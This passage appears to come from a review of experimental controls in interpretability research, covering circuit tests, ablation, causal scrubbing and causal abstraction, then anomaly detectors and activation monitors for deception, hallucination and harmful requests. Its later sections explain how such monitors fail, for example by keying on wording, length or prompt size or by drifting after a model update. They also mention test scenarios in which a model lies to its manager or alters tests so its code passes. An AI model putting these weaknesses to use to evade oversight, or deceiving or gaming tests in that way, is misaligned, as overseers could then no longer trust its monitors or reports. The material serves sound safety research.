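Some circuits pass the random-circuit control easily. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for circuits that handle the difference between living and non-living things. Across four language models, the smallest circuits to reach 85% faithfulness scored 86 to 94 percentage points higher than random sets of edges of the same size. The random sets must have scored close to zero, so the raw faithfulness score was not misleading in this case.

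Random circuits are a weaker control when researchers pick their edges one at a time, because the edges may not form a complete path from input to output, and a circuit without such a path can't do the task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, avoided this by adding random paths from input to output until the circuit was large enough. They then tested whether a proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90% of such circuits. With 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05, the proposed circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass.

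Four circuits previously found in trained transformers were all more faithful than the random circuits they were compared with. The IOI circuit and a circuit for completing a range of years (the "greater-than" task) were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the network's size. The circuits for continuing repeated text (induction) and for naming arguments in Python documentation (docstring) were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the network's size.

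Shi and colleagues also applied three stricter tests. A circuit passes the equivalence test if it and the full network outscore each other about equally often. It passes the independence test if, after it is removed, the remaining network's scores no longer depend on the original network's. It passes the minimality test if every edge matters more than an edge from a randomly added path. They used two transformers compiled from known programs as positive controls, since the circuits in these models are known with certainty.

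| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstrings | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| IOI | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Greater-than | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The equivalence test is strict because it counts how often the circuit or the network scores higher, but not by how much. A circuit that scored slightly lower than the network on every prompt would fail, even if it always gave the same answer. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss one.

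The minimality results show that about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, counts the recovery of published circuits as evidence that a new circuit is genuine. If published circuits contain this many unnecessary edges, a method could miss some of those edges and still be right. Compiled programs are better positive controls, although they may be easier to analyse than trained networks. *MechRL* also checks necessity and compares its circuits with random ones of the same size, tests that do not depend on the published circuits being correct.

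### Replacement values

Researchers usually replace a signal with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on another prompt (resampling).

Suppose a component's output is always close to 5. Later layers may depend on that constant, so setting the output to zero could do great damage even though the component carries almost no information about the prompt. Replacing the output with its average would do almost no damage. But an average may be a value that never occurs in normal use, such as 0 for a component that outputs either 1 or −1. Resampling, which substitutes the component's output on another prompt, uses values that do occur, but it introduces information from that prompt and preserves whatever the two prompts share. If both prompts call for a name, for example, resampling cannot reveal which components establish that a name should come next.

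Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested how often researchers would pick the worse of two circuits by choosing the one with the higher faithfulness score. They swapped some parts of published circuits for others, keeping the size the same. For each pair, they measured faithfulness on one set of prompts as the similarity between the output probabilities of the circuit and the full network. On another set, they measured how often the circuit gave the network's answer or, for the greater-than task, a valid year. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

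| Task | Resampling | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
| Greater-than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstrings | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronyms | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On the greater-than task, choosing the circuit with higher faithfulness under zero ablation was worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the preferred circuit scored about 26 percentage points lower than the other on average.

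Geng and colleagues always used resampling to measure behaviour, which partly accounts for the low error rates in the resampling column, so these results do not show that resampling is best. A study that measured behaviour under zero ablation might favour zero ablation. The more robust finding is that the ranking of the same circuits can change when only the replacement value changes. Misranking was also more common among circuits produced by four automatic search methods, affecting 13% to 24% of pairs under resampling. Restoring some of the network's original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent misrankings. This supports the idea that the artificial state causes many of the errors, though the researchers had selected both the cases and the signals.

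The choice of replacement values can matter just as much in tests of necessity. Shi and colleagues found that ablating the IOI or greater-than circuit with values from an altered prompt did more damage than ablating the entire network, but this pattern disappeared under zero ablation. When all of a network's signals come from another prompt, it gives a coherent answer to that prompt, whereas a partly replaced network has to combine signals from both prompts. A large drop in performance can therefore come from conflicting signals rather than from the removal of something essential.

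Some circuit evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A fair random-circuit control has to follow the same rule for keeping edges and match the number that actually remain active.

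### Unrelated tasks and scrambled weights

Ablation can show that components are necessary for a task without showing that they are specific to it. Deleting the vectors that represent the input words would destroy almost any behaviour in a language model, including indirect object identification (IOI), but those vectors are not a circuit for IOI in particular. A suitable control is to test the same ablation on another task that the network performs about equally well. If the ablation damages both tasks equally, the circuit is not specific to the first. Some overlap is expected, though, because related tasks often share components.

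Makou and colleagues used a version of this control to test whether language models process common and rare words differently. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Circuits from one band also worked on the others, even though their edges differed in ways that might suggest different mechanisms. In all but the smallest model, edges shared by most bands preserved at least 99% of circuit performance.

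A test that never finds a difference would give the same result, so they added a positive control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components in six of these networks, and the circuit analysis detected the difference in all six. The analysis could still miss finer specialization, such as separate features within one component.

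Scrambled weights, the null model for features in an earlier section, are hard to use for circuits because a random network usually can't do the task. If its accuracy is 50.4% and the fully ablated baseline is 50%, a circuit that reaches 50.4% by luck has a faithfulness of 100%. A more useful test is whether the search can find a circuit that reproduces the random network's behavior and is as small as the one found in the trained network. If it can, finding a small circuit is not evidence of a learned mechanism.

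### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit can beat every random circuit without being the only one that works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested each possible circuit by deleting everything outside it, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in all.

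As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two to five units, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had multiple interpretations. Training networks on several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because each unit then had more to compute, but multiple interpretations remained.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers counted every working circuit rather than only the smallest, so some may differ only by an edge that has no effect. Some interpretations are the same account in different words. In one example network, two of the listed algorithms are "at least one input is true, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are true". They can use the same two units and differ only in which activation counts as true. However, other explanations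 place the same step in different units, and relabelling does not remove that difference.

It is less clear how far the result applies to large models. XOR has only four possible inputs, so many mechanisms can produce the right outputs, and a richer task would rule out more of them. But Makou and colleagues found that circuits in Pythia models also varied between repeated searches on the same kind of input. They suggest that each search finds one of several interchangeable circuits.

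Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be good enough without being unique if it predicts or controls behaviour. This is persuasive for someone who wants to change a network's output and can check the result directly. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where explanations that agree on every tested prompt may disagree. Those inputs are therefore good for testing competing circuits against each other.

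### Backup pathways

Non-uniqueness is a particular problem for tests of necessity. Suppose that two attention heads can each supply the right name. Removing either one lowers accuracy from 100% to 98%, but removing both lowers it to 50%. Researchers would conclude that neither head matters if they ablated one at a time, but that each is sufficient if they kept one at a time.

In real networks too, ablating an apparently important component can leave behaviour unchanged because other pathways make up for the loss. Méloux and colleagues' salmon paper cites work from 2023 that named this the "hydra effect". A small drop in performance therefore shows that the network can work without the component, but not that the component was unused before the ablation.

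Ablating components in groups can help reveal backups that single ablations miss. Researchers can rank a circuit's edges by their individual effects and remove more and more of them together, as Shi and colleagues did in their minimality experiments. If performance drops only when two particular heads are both removed, each was probably a backup for the other. The number of possible groups grows too quickly to test them all, and larger groups need larger random controls because removing many unrelated components hurts performance by itself.

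### Removing one direction

The same redundancy can occur within a single layer. After training a probe, researchers often remove the direction it found from the activations and measure how much performance falls. For an activation h and a direction w of length one, the altered activation is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

The change in performance after an ablation shows whether the network needed the property only if the property is gone from h′. *Refit the Probe* gives a counterexample in which the activation stores the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe reads the first copy, the ablation leaves h′ = (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second copy. Performance collapses if the rest of the network also reads the first copy, even though h′ still contains y. If the rest of the network reads the second copy instead, performance doesn't change, even though the network depends on y.

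The study tested this by training a new probe after each ablation. The networks tracked whether the number of ones so far was odd (parity), the net result of a series of rearrangements of three objects, or the current depth of nested brackets. After one direction was removed, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original in 58 of 60 cases.

As a stronger test, the study removed one probe direction after another until a new probe did no better than chance or 100 of the layer's 128 dimensions had been removed. The control was to remove a random subspace of the same size. On parity and the rearrangement task, removing one direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9%. Removing the full set lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while removing random subspaces lowered it by at most 4%. The table gives four examples, with losses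 measured as a share of the gap between normal performance and chance. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and Mamba-2 belongs to a newer family that also carries a running state.

| Network and task | New probe's accuracy after removal | Chance | Loss | Loss from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, parity | 52% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Transformer, rearrangements | 19% | 17% | 97% | 4% |
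| LSTM, parity | 86% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Transformer, brackets | 31% | 9% | 93% | 59% |

The first two rows are convincing. In the third, a new probe was still 86% accurate, so by the study's own standard the information was still there. The LSTM clearly depends on the removed directions, but the result does not show that it failed because it lacked the information. In the last row, removing most of the layer at random was also very destructive, so the comparison is fairer with 32 directions, where the loss was 83% for the probe directions and 4% for random ones.

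Random directions also need to match the direction being tested. When researchers add a vector to the activations, a random vector of the same length is a natural control. When they remove a direction, the control needs to match how much the activations vary along it, because this differs greatly between directions. *Refit the Probe* therefore included random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's. Removing these never reduced performance by more than 0.4%, so when removing a probe direction did damage, the amount of variation removed was not the reason. In one pretrained Mamba model, the activations varied no more along the parity probe's direction than along an ordinary random direction, so the lack of effect from removing it was uninformative.

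All these probes were linear, so information could survive in a form they cannot detect. But training one new probe is easy and can show that a single-direction ablation failed to remove its target.

### Causal scrubbing

Circuit tests are used to find where a behaviour comes from, but a fuller explanation also describes what each part computes. Causal scrubbing tests such a description by replacing activations with others that should be equivalent if the description is correct. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component registers only whether a number is greater than 3. Replacing its activation for 5 with its activation for 8 should then make no difference. If the network's average error rises after many such swaps, some part of the hypothesis is wrong.

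*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on artificial programs whose workings are known. In one experiment, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tried hypotheses with all 24 possible orders. The more steps a hypothesis got wrong, the larger the error, so the method can distinguish better explanations from worse ones.

But a hypothesis can pass because it is vague. The hypothesis "this part sorts the list" fits any sorting algorithm, so testing it cannot show which one the network uses. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that the output depends on every detail of the input permits no swaps between different inputs, so it passes automatically and explains nothing. One remedy is to report how many swaps each hypothesis allows and compare only hypotheses that are about equally specific.

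A false hypothesis can also pass if its errors cancel out. In another example, a program should add up a list but always gives a total that is 2 too high. The last number is either 1 or −1. The false hypothesis claims that the program ignores this number, so scrubbing swaps it at random:

- In half of the cases, the number stays the same and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter, 1 becomes −1, the total falls by 2 and the error is 0.
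- In a quarter, −1 becomes 1, the total rises by 2 and the error is 4.

The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis passes perfectly. But the error changed by 2 in half of the cases, an average absolute change of 1. Under the correct hypothesis it would never change, so checking individual examples would expose the mistake. Cancellation requires some errors to shrink, so it is more likely when a network performs poorly. A commenter on the post points out that scrubbing tests a prediction of a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses can lead to true predictions. A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one.

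### Causal abstraction on random networks

Causal abstraction works in the other direction. Researchers start with an algorithm and look for its variables inside the network. For IOI, a simple algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA. To find it:

1. Train an alignment map that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, and set some of these aside for the variable.
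2. Run the network on two prompts and copy those coordinates from the second run into the first.
3. Convert the result back into ordinary activations and let the network finish.
4. Check whether its answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy. The alignment map is trained, so it can learn to produce the right answers itself. The method may therefore still have the main weakness of probes, even though it changes activations and observes the effect.

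*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted map can align almost any algorithm with any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that later layers can produce any answer if given the right activation. A complex enough map can then identify both prompts, work out the right answer and choose an activation that produces it.

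The experiments extend beyond the proof to networks that cannot do the task. A flexible non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on IOI in Pythia models with random weights. The largest of these models began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map had almost perfect accuracy from the start. On a simpler task, a flexible map exceeded 80% accuracy in a small random network.

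Sutter and colleagues also found evidence for the usual reply, which is to restrict the map. The scores of linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activations, followed the network's own performance much more closely during training. With this restriction, a random network is an effective negative control again. However, a linear map will miss any variable that the network stores in a non-linear form. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may perform part of the task themselves.

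Philosophers faced a similar problem with the claim that a physical system performs a computation. Early accounts required only some mapping between physical and computational states, and critics argued that this made the claim trivial. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts this debate and connects the question of which mappings to allow with generalization and prediction.

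Researchers can check whether an alignment map generalizes without requiring it to be linear. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sets of names, its accuracy on the new names was low, although it had generalized to new sentences with familiar names. A map that had found the ABAB or ABBA pattern should not depend on the names. Researchers can therefore choose the class of maps in advance, train the same class on random networks, and test it on inputs that change everything the algorithm ignores. If a non-linear map passed on the trained network and failed on the random ones, that would be much better evidence that the trained network implements the algorithm than a perfect score on familiar names.

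## Controls for anomaly detectors and activation monitors

Unlike tests of circuits, anomaly detection is meant to work without a proposed explanation of how the network operates. Researchers record a model's activations while it behaves acceptably, describe them statistically, and flag later inputs whose activations don't fit the description. The method is attractive because nobody has to know in advance what will go wrong.

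Other activation monitors are probes that developers train on labelled examples of a specific problem, such as deception or harmful requests. Both types are meant to run while a model is in use, so a false positive can block a harmless request or waste an investigator's time.

### Distance from normal activations

A common measure of how far an activation x is from normal is the Mahalanobis distance D. If μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, then

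D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The inverse of Σ makes a deviation count for less in directions where normal activations already vary a lot. Suppose that two units each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. For an input that gives the values a and b, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) both have a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the mean. But D² is 4.2 for the first and 80 for the second, because the two units normally rise and fall together. If the normal activations are Gaussian, the share of them with a larger D² than a given point is e^(−D²/2) in two dimensions. That share is about 12% for (2, 2) and practically zero for (2, −2). A cutoff of D² = 9.2 would flag 1% of normal inputs.

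A real layer has thousands of dimensions. Σ has no inverse unless there are more normal examples than dimensions, so researchers with small samples have to reduce the number of dimensions or adjust Σ first.

The distance measures how unusual an activation is, whatever the reason. If all the normal examples were in English, a harmless question in French might land at (2, −2) and trigger the detector. A harmful request might land at (0.5, 0.5), where D² is only 0.26 and about 88% of normal inputs have a larger distance.

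### Harmless changes

A change of topic, language, length or format can move activations as much as a change in behaviour. If the normal test inputs closely resemble the ones used to fit the detector, and the abnormal ones come from a different source, the detector can get a nearly perfect score by measuring novelty. This is the spectrum bias of medical studies in another form. Several controls can expose it:

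- Harmless but unfamiliar inputs show how often the detector flags novelty alone.
- Harmless inputs that match the wording of harmful ones show whether it depends on phrasing.
- Models with and without a planted behaviour, tested on the same inputs, show whether it responds to the behaviour or to the inputs that usually trigger it.
- Ordinary traffic shows how many false alarms users would face.
- Cheap baselines, such as the length of the response or a classifier that reads only the text, show whether the activations add anything.

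*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) uses negative controls to test a probe that separates politically sensitive prompts from matched controls. The study trains "null probes" on harmless pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If the null probes are just as accurate, the political probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything specific to political sensitivity. The comparison is especially necessary because the study measures accuracy on the 48 prompts used for training. With thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels on so few examples.

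### Quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models with a planted behaviour. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The detectors learned only from easy Alice questions, then had to distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions.

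In the original version of this task, a detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They trained the detectors on four of the Alice-like names and tested them on twelve other names of each type, so the harmless test prompts were also unfamiliar, in both name and difficulty. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral scored no better on any task except modular addition, and in many cases it scored much worse. This suggests that the names had accounted for part of the earlier success.

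On the harder version, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, but scores varied widely between tasks. The mean AUROC across all the detectors was at least 0.86 on every arithmetic task, but for Llama it was close to 0.5 on questions about city populations and on judging sentiment. Llama had learned the planted behaviour on both of those tasks, so the detectors had failed to detect it.

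An accidental negative control showed the opposite error, an alarm that doesn't mean the model is misbehaving. Mistral barely learned to answer modular addition differently for Bob, but the detectors still separated the two sets of prompts with an average AUROC of 0.88, and the best detector scored close to 1. Since the answers hardly differed, the detectors must have been responding to something else, perhaps the type of name or some internal preparation for Bob's rule that didn't reach the output.

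The remaining results fit this reading. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so he and Alice agree on some questions. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on those questions than on the ones where they disagreed (0.83 against 0.79 for Mistral), so it was not specifically detecting wrong answers, though it could still have been detecting the use of the rule. Fitting the same detector to the original model, before it had learned anything about Bob, would help to settle this. If that detector separated the names equally well, the planted behaviour would not be needed to explain the result.

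Agreement between detectors does little to validate them. The Mahalanobis scores correlated at 0.97 with those of another outlier method and at 0.99 with a count of newly active SAE features. All three depend on the same activations, and Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors mostly draw the same distinction.

### Deception and the missing positive control

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published linear probes for deception. It set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat responses would trigger an alarm. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that the AUROC for separating deceptive responses from these control responses was above 0.998 on one model, and that the 1% threshold missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset.

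It is sensible to set a monitor's threshold using ordinary chat, because most of the monitor's inputs will be ordinary. But distinguishing the deceptive test responses from ordinary chat is easy, because they also differ in subject and style. A harder test would compare them with honest answers to the same questions in the same scenarios.

The deceptive examples raise a more basic problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons:

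- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably not trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a role. In one scenario used to test Apollo's probes, the model acts as a trading bot that receives an illegal tip and can then lie to its manager about it.
- The prompt may have changed what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to get it to drop the claim, so its false statements about its identity may have been sincere.

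Smith and colleagues draw their evidence on role-play from MASK, a dataset for measuring whether models lie. They asked four models whether the MASK system prompts were like those they would expect in real use. Three of the models found most of the prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that such questions may draw a model's attention to artificiality it might not otherwise have considered.

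One proposed solution is to label a response as deceptive if the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Such labels are usually clear, but they create a new confound. Every positive example contains words about deceiving someone, so a probe that detects those words would get the same score as one that detects deception. Testing the probe on deception that the model doesn't put into words would require labels that this method can't provide.

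These arguments show that a high AUROC on role-play supports only a claim about role-play, not that deception probes fail. Smith and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to specify an observable behaviour, such as a coding model altering tests so that its program passes. A probe for that behaviour could have proper positive and negative controls, but it would not be a general deception detector.

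### Hallucination and the length of the answer

Hallucinations, in which a model states falsehoods fluently, are easier to label because researchers can check the facts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared several hallucination detectors with the simplest baseline, answer length. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, and another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The table gives the average AUROC when each prompt began with five sample answers.

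| Detector | What it uses | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement in meaning among ten answers | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Eigenscore | Activations for several answers | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | Activations | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Average length | Length of several answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Spread of lengths | Length of several answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Single length | Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |

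Neither of the two detectors that read activations beat the best length baseline on either model. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the best length baseline differed between the models and a user would not know which to choose. Semantic entropy beat every length baseline on both models, but only by about 0.02, and it uses the model's answers instead of its activations.

Eigenscore also correlated with length, at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. That alone does not make it invalid, because wrong answers tended to be longer in these datasets, so even a perfect detector would correlate somewhat with length.

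Labels can add to the problem if they also depend on answer length. Many earlier studies labelled answers using ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE cutoff, whether or not they were correct. On one dataset, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.93 for Mistral with ROUGE labels but 0.68 with labels from the language model. The AUROC was inflated with ROUGE labels because both the detector and the labels depended on length.

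A fairer control is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) did this for an activation-based detector by dividing the outputs into four equal groups by length. In every group, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.955 and beat an external language-model judge by 0.01 to 0.07, so length can't explain much of that result. Among the longest tenth of outputs, the detector scored 0.865 and the judge 0.803, but with only 31 examples the difference could be due to chance.

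The strength of the length baseline varies a great deal between tasks, so researchers have to run it on each new dataset. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, a classifier using only length had an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and the type of question and case raised it only to 0.858. But for narrow questions with short answers, length was no better than chance (0.449). *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that one model's hallucination rate rose from 27% among the shortest fifth of responses to 85% among the longest, but length did not explain the performance of all the detectors in that study.

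### Harmful requests and harmless wording

For probes that detect harmful requests, the corresponding shortcut is vocabulary and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models from three families to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% and usually above 95%. This shows that the datasets were easy to classify by wording alone, but it doesn't establish that the probes relied on wording.

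To test probes that detect harmful prompts, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers had the same harmless content rephrased, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the probes had evidently relied heavily on the form of the request. They also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

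The information the probes needed seems to have been available, because the models were right at least 96.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them whether prompts were safe. The researchers conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Their probes were trained to distinguish general instructions from harmful requests, so training did not penalize them for relying on phrasing. Harmless prompts worded like the harmful ones can serve as training data as well as controls.

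### False alarms in deployed systems

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data included "hard negatives", legitimate security questions that resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a past breach or check code for weaknesses. They tested the probes on new hard negatives, on ordinary coding requests, and on the same kind of coding requests embedded in prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

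The table compares two probes with two Gemini models instructed to classify each prompt. The last column gives the percentage of short harmful requests that each method missed, and the other columns give false-alarm rates, also as percentages.

| Method | Ordinary short prompts | Hard negatives | Ordinary long prompts | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 16.0 |
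| Selected probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Maximum-score probe | 1.1 | 6.0 | 82.1 | 9.5 |

The harmless change in the last row is prompt length. The maximum-score probe performed much like the others on short prompts, but it flagged 82% of harmless long ones. It uses the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, so every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and about 59% for one of 900,000. The selected probe averages scores over short windows before taking the maximum, which kept its false alarm rate on long prompts to 1.2%.

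The selected probe produced roughly ten times as many false alarms on hard negatives as on ordinary short prompts. A single overall rate would hide the fact that people who work in computer security would be stopped far more often than everyone else. Kramár and colleagues deliberately accepted this disparity when they set the threshold, giving a false alarm on ordinary prompts 25 times the weight of one on a hard negative.

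*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a shadow deployment, where the system ran on production traffic without acting on its results, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Its predecessor, which had no probes, had a reported refusal rate of 0.38%.

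Some of the flags may have been correct, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of the traffic. The share of flags that were false depends on how rare real misuse is, as in the earlier example of a collapse alarm. The 0.05% figure is for the whole system, and the first-stage probe can raise many more false alarms than that because the second stage dismisses most of them.

### What activations add to the text

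One argument for probes is that they add almost no computation, because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When Flash classified the 8% of prompts with the most uncertain probe scores and the probe classified the rest, the error was lower than with either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. Anthropic found in 2025 that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model.

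Testing whether activations improve detection requires comparing the activation monitor with one that reads only the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe predicted whether a model would correctly answer questions about the period before its training cutoff. The probe did better than always guessing the more common outcome, but most of that advantage disappeared against a baseline that used features of the prompt.

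Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, compared text-only, activation and combined monitors, setting each threshold on separate data with the aim of keeping false alarms below 5%. The table covers three tasks, in this order: recognizing high-stakes conversations, predicting whether a model would refuse a request, and predicting whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in a tool's output. It gives the share of cases detected, with the actual false-alarm rate in brackets.

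| Task | Text only | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 38% (0.3%) | 50% (1.0%) | 64% (0.7%) |
| Refusals | 61% (4.7%) | 72% (1.8%) | 72% (2.4%) |
| Planted instructions | 5% (2.7%) | 5% (0%) | 3% (0%) |

The result for refusals is the most convincing because the activation monitor detected more cases than the text-only monitor, with fewer false alarms. That text-only monitor was fairly strong, since it included predictions from a 14-billion-parameter language model. The gain on high-stakes conversations is harder to judge because the text monitor used only word features. It also raised fewer false alarms than the other two monitors, so part of the gain may come from the text monitor's stricter threshold.

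On the third task, activations added nothing. The thresholds also failed to carry over to the test data, where the monitors that used activations raised false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases despite a 10% limit. A version that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.92, yet at the 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 positive cases. A monitor can have a high AUROC because it ranks typical cases correctly and still miss positive cases when few false alarms are allowed, because the threshold then depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

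Gao counted false alarms per case, and each case had ten attempts. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 40%. On a fourth task, Gao had only 23 independent negative cases for setting the threshold. A 5% limit requires at least 59, as in the earlier calculation for training runs, so Gao reported no detection rate for that task.

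Activations hold no information about the input that the text lacks, as in the earlier argument about probes and mutual information. If an activation monitor outperforms a text monitor, then a small probe can extract something that the text monitor could not, which is still useful in practice.

Whether activation probes outperform prompted language models can depend on how much suitable training data the probes have. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on real ones. Their online summary of the same name reports that the probes caught about 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with about 55% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given a written instruction. But after training on 256 labelled examples from the target data, the probes' average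 AUROC rose from 0.91 to more than 0.97, higher than every baseline. A developer who can label a few hundred real conversations may therefore get a better monitor with about a millionth of the computation.

### Thresholds after a model update

A monitor that passes every control can still fail when the developer updates the model it monitors. Shire and Kim trained probes for harmful prompts, set the threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm, and then left both unchanged while they replaced the model with a newer version. Their main results cover 18 comparisons based on 16 public updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

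AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in the cases where the threshold failed. If an update raises the scores of harmless and harmful prompts by the same amount, their ranking, and therefore AUROC, stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. With normally distributed scores, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%.

Shire and Kim also compared two ways to detect the damage without new labels, and the results again showed that detecting a change is different from detecting a harmful one. A general statistical test for any change in the scores of stored harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates but also flagged almost half of the harmless updates. The other method used the mean and spread of the same scores to estimate the new false-alarm rate. It caught 92% of the damaging updates and cleared 90% of the rest.

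Resetting the threshold using the stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first part of the study. However, the stored prompts have to resemble current traffic, and measuring how many harmful prompts the monitor now misses still requires labelled harmful prompts.
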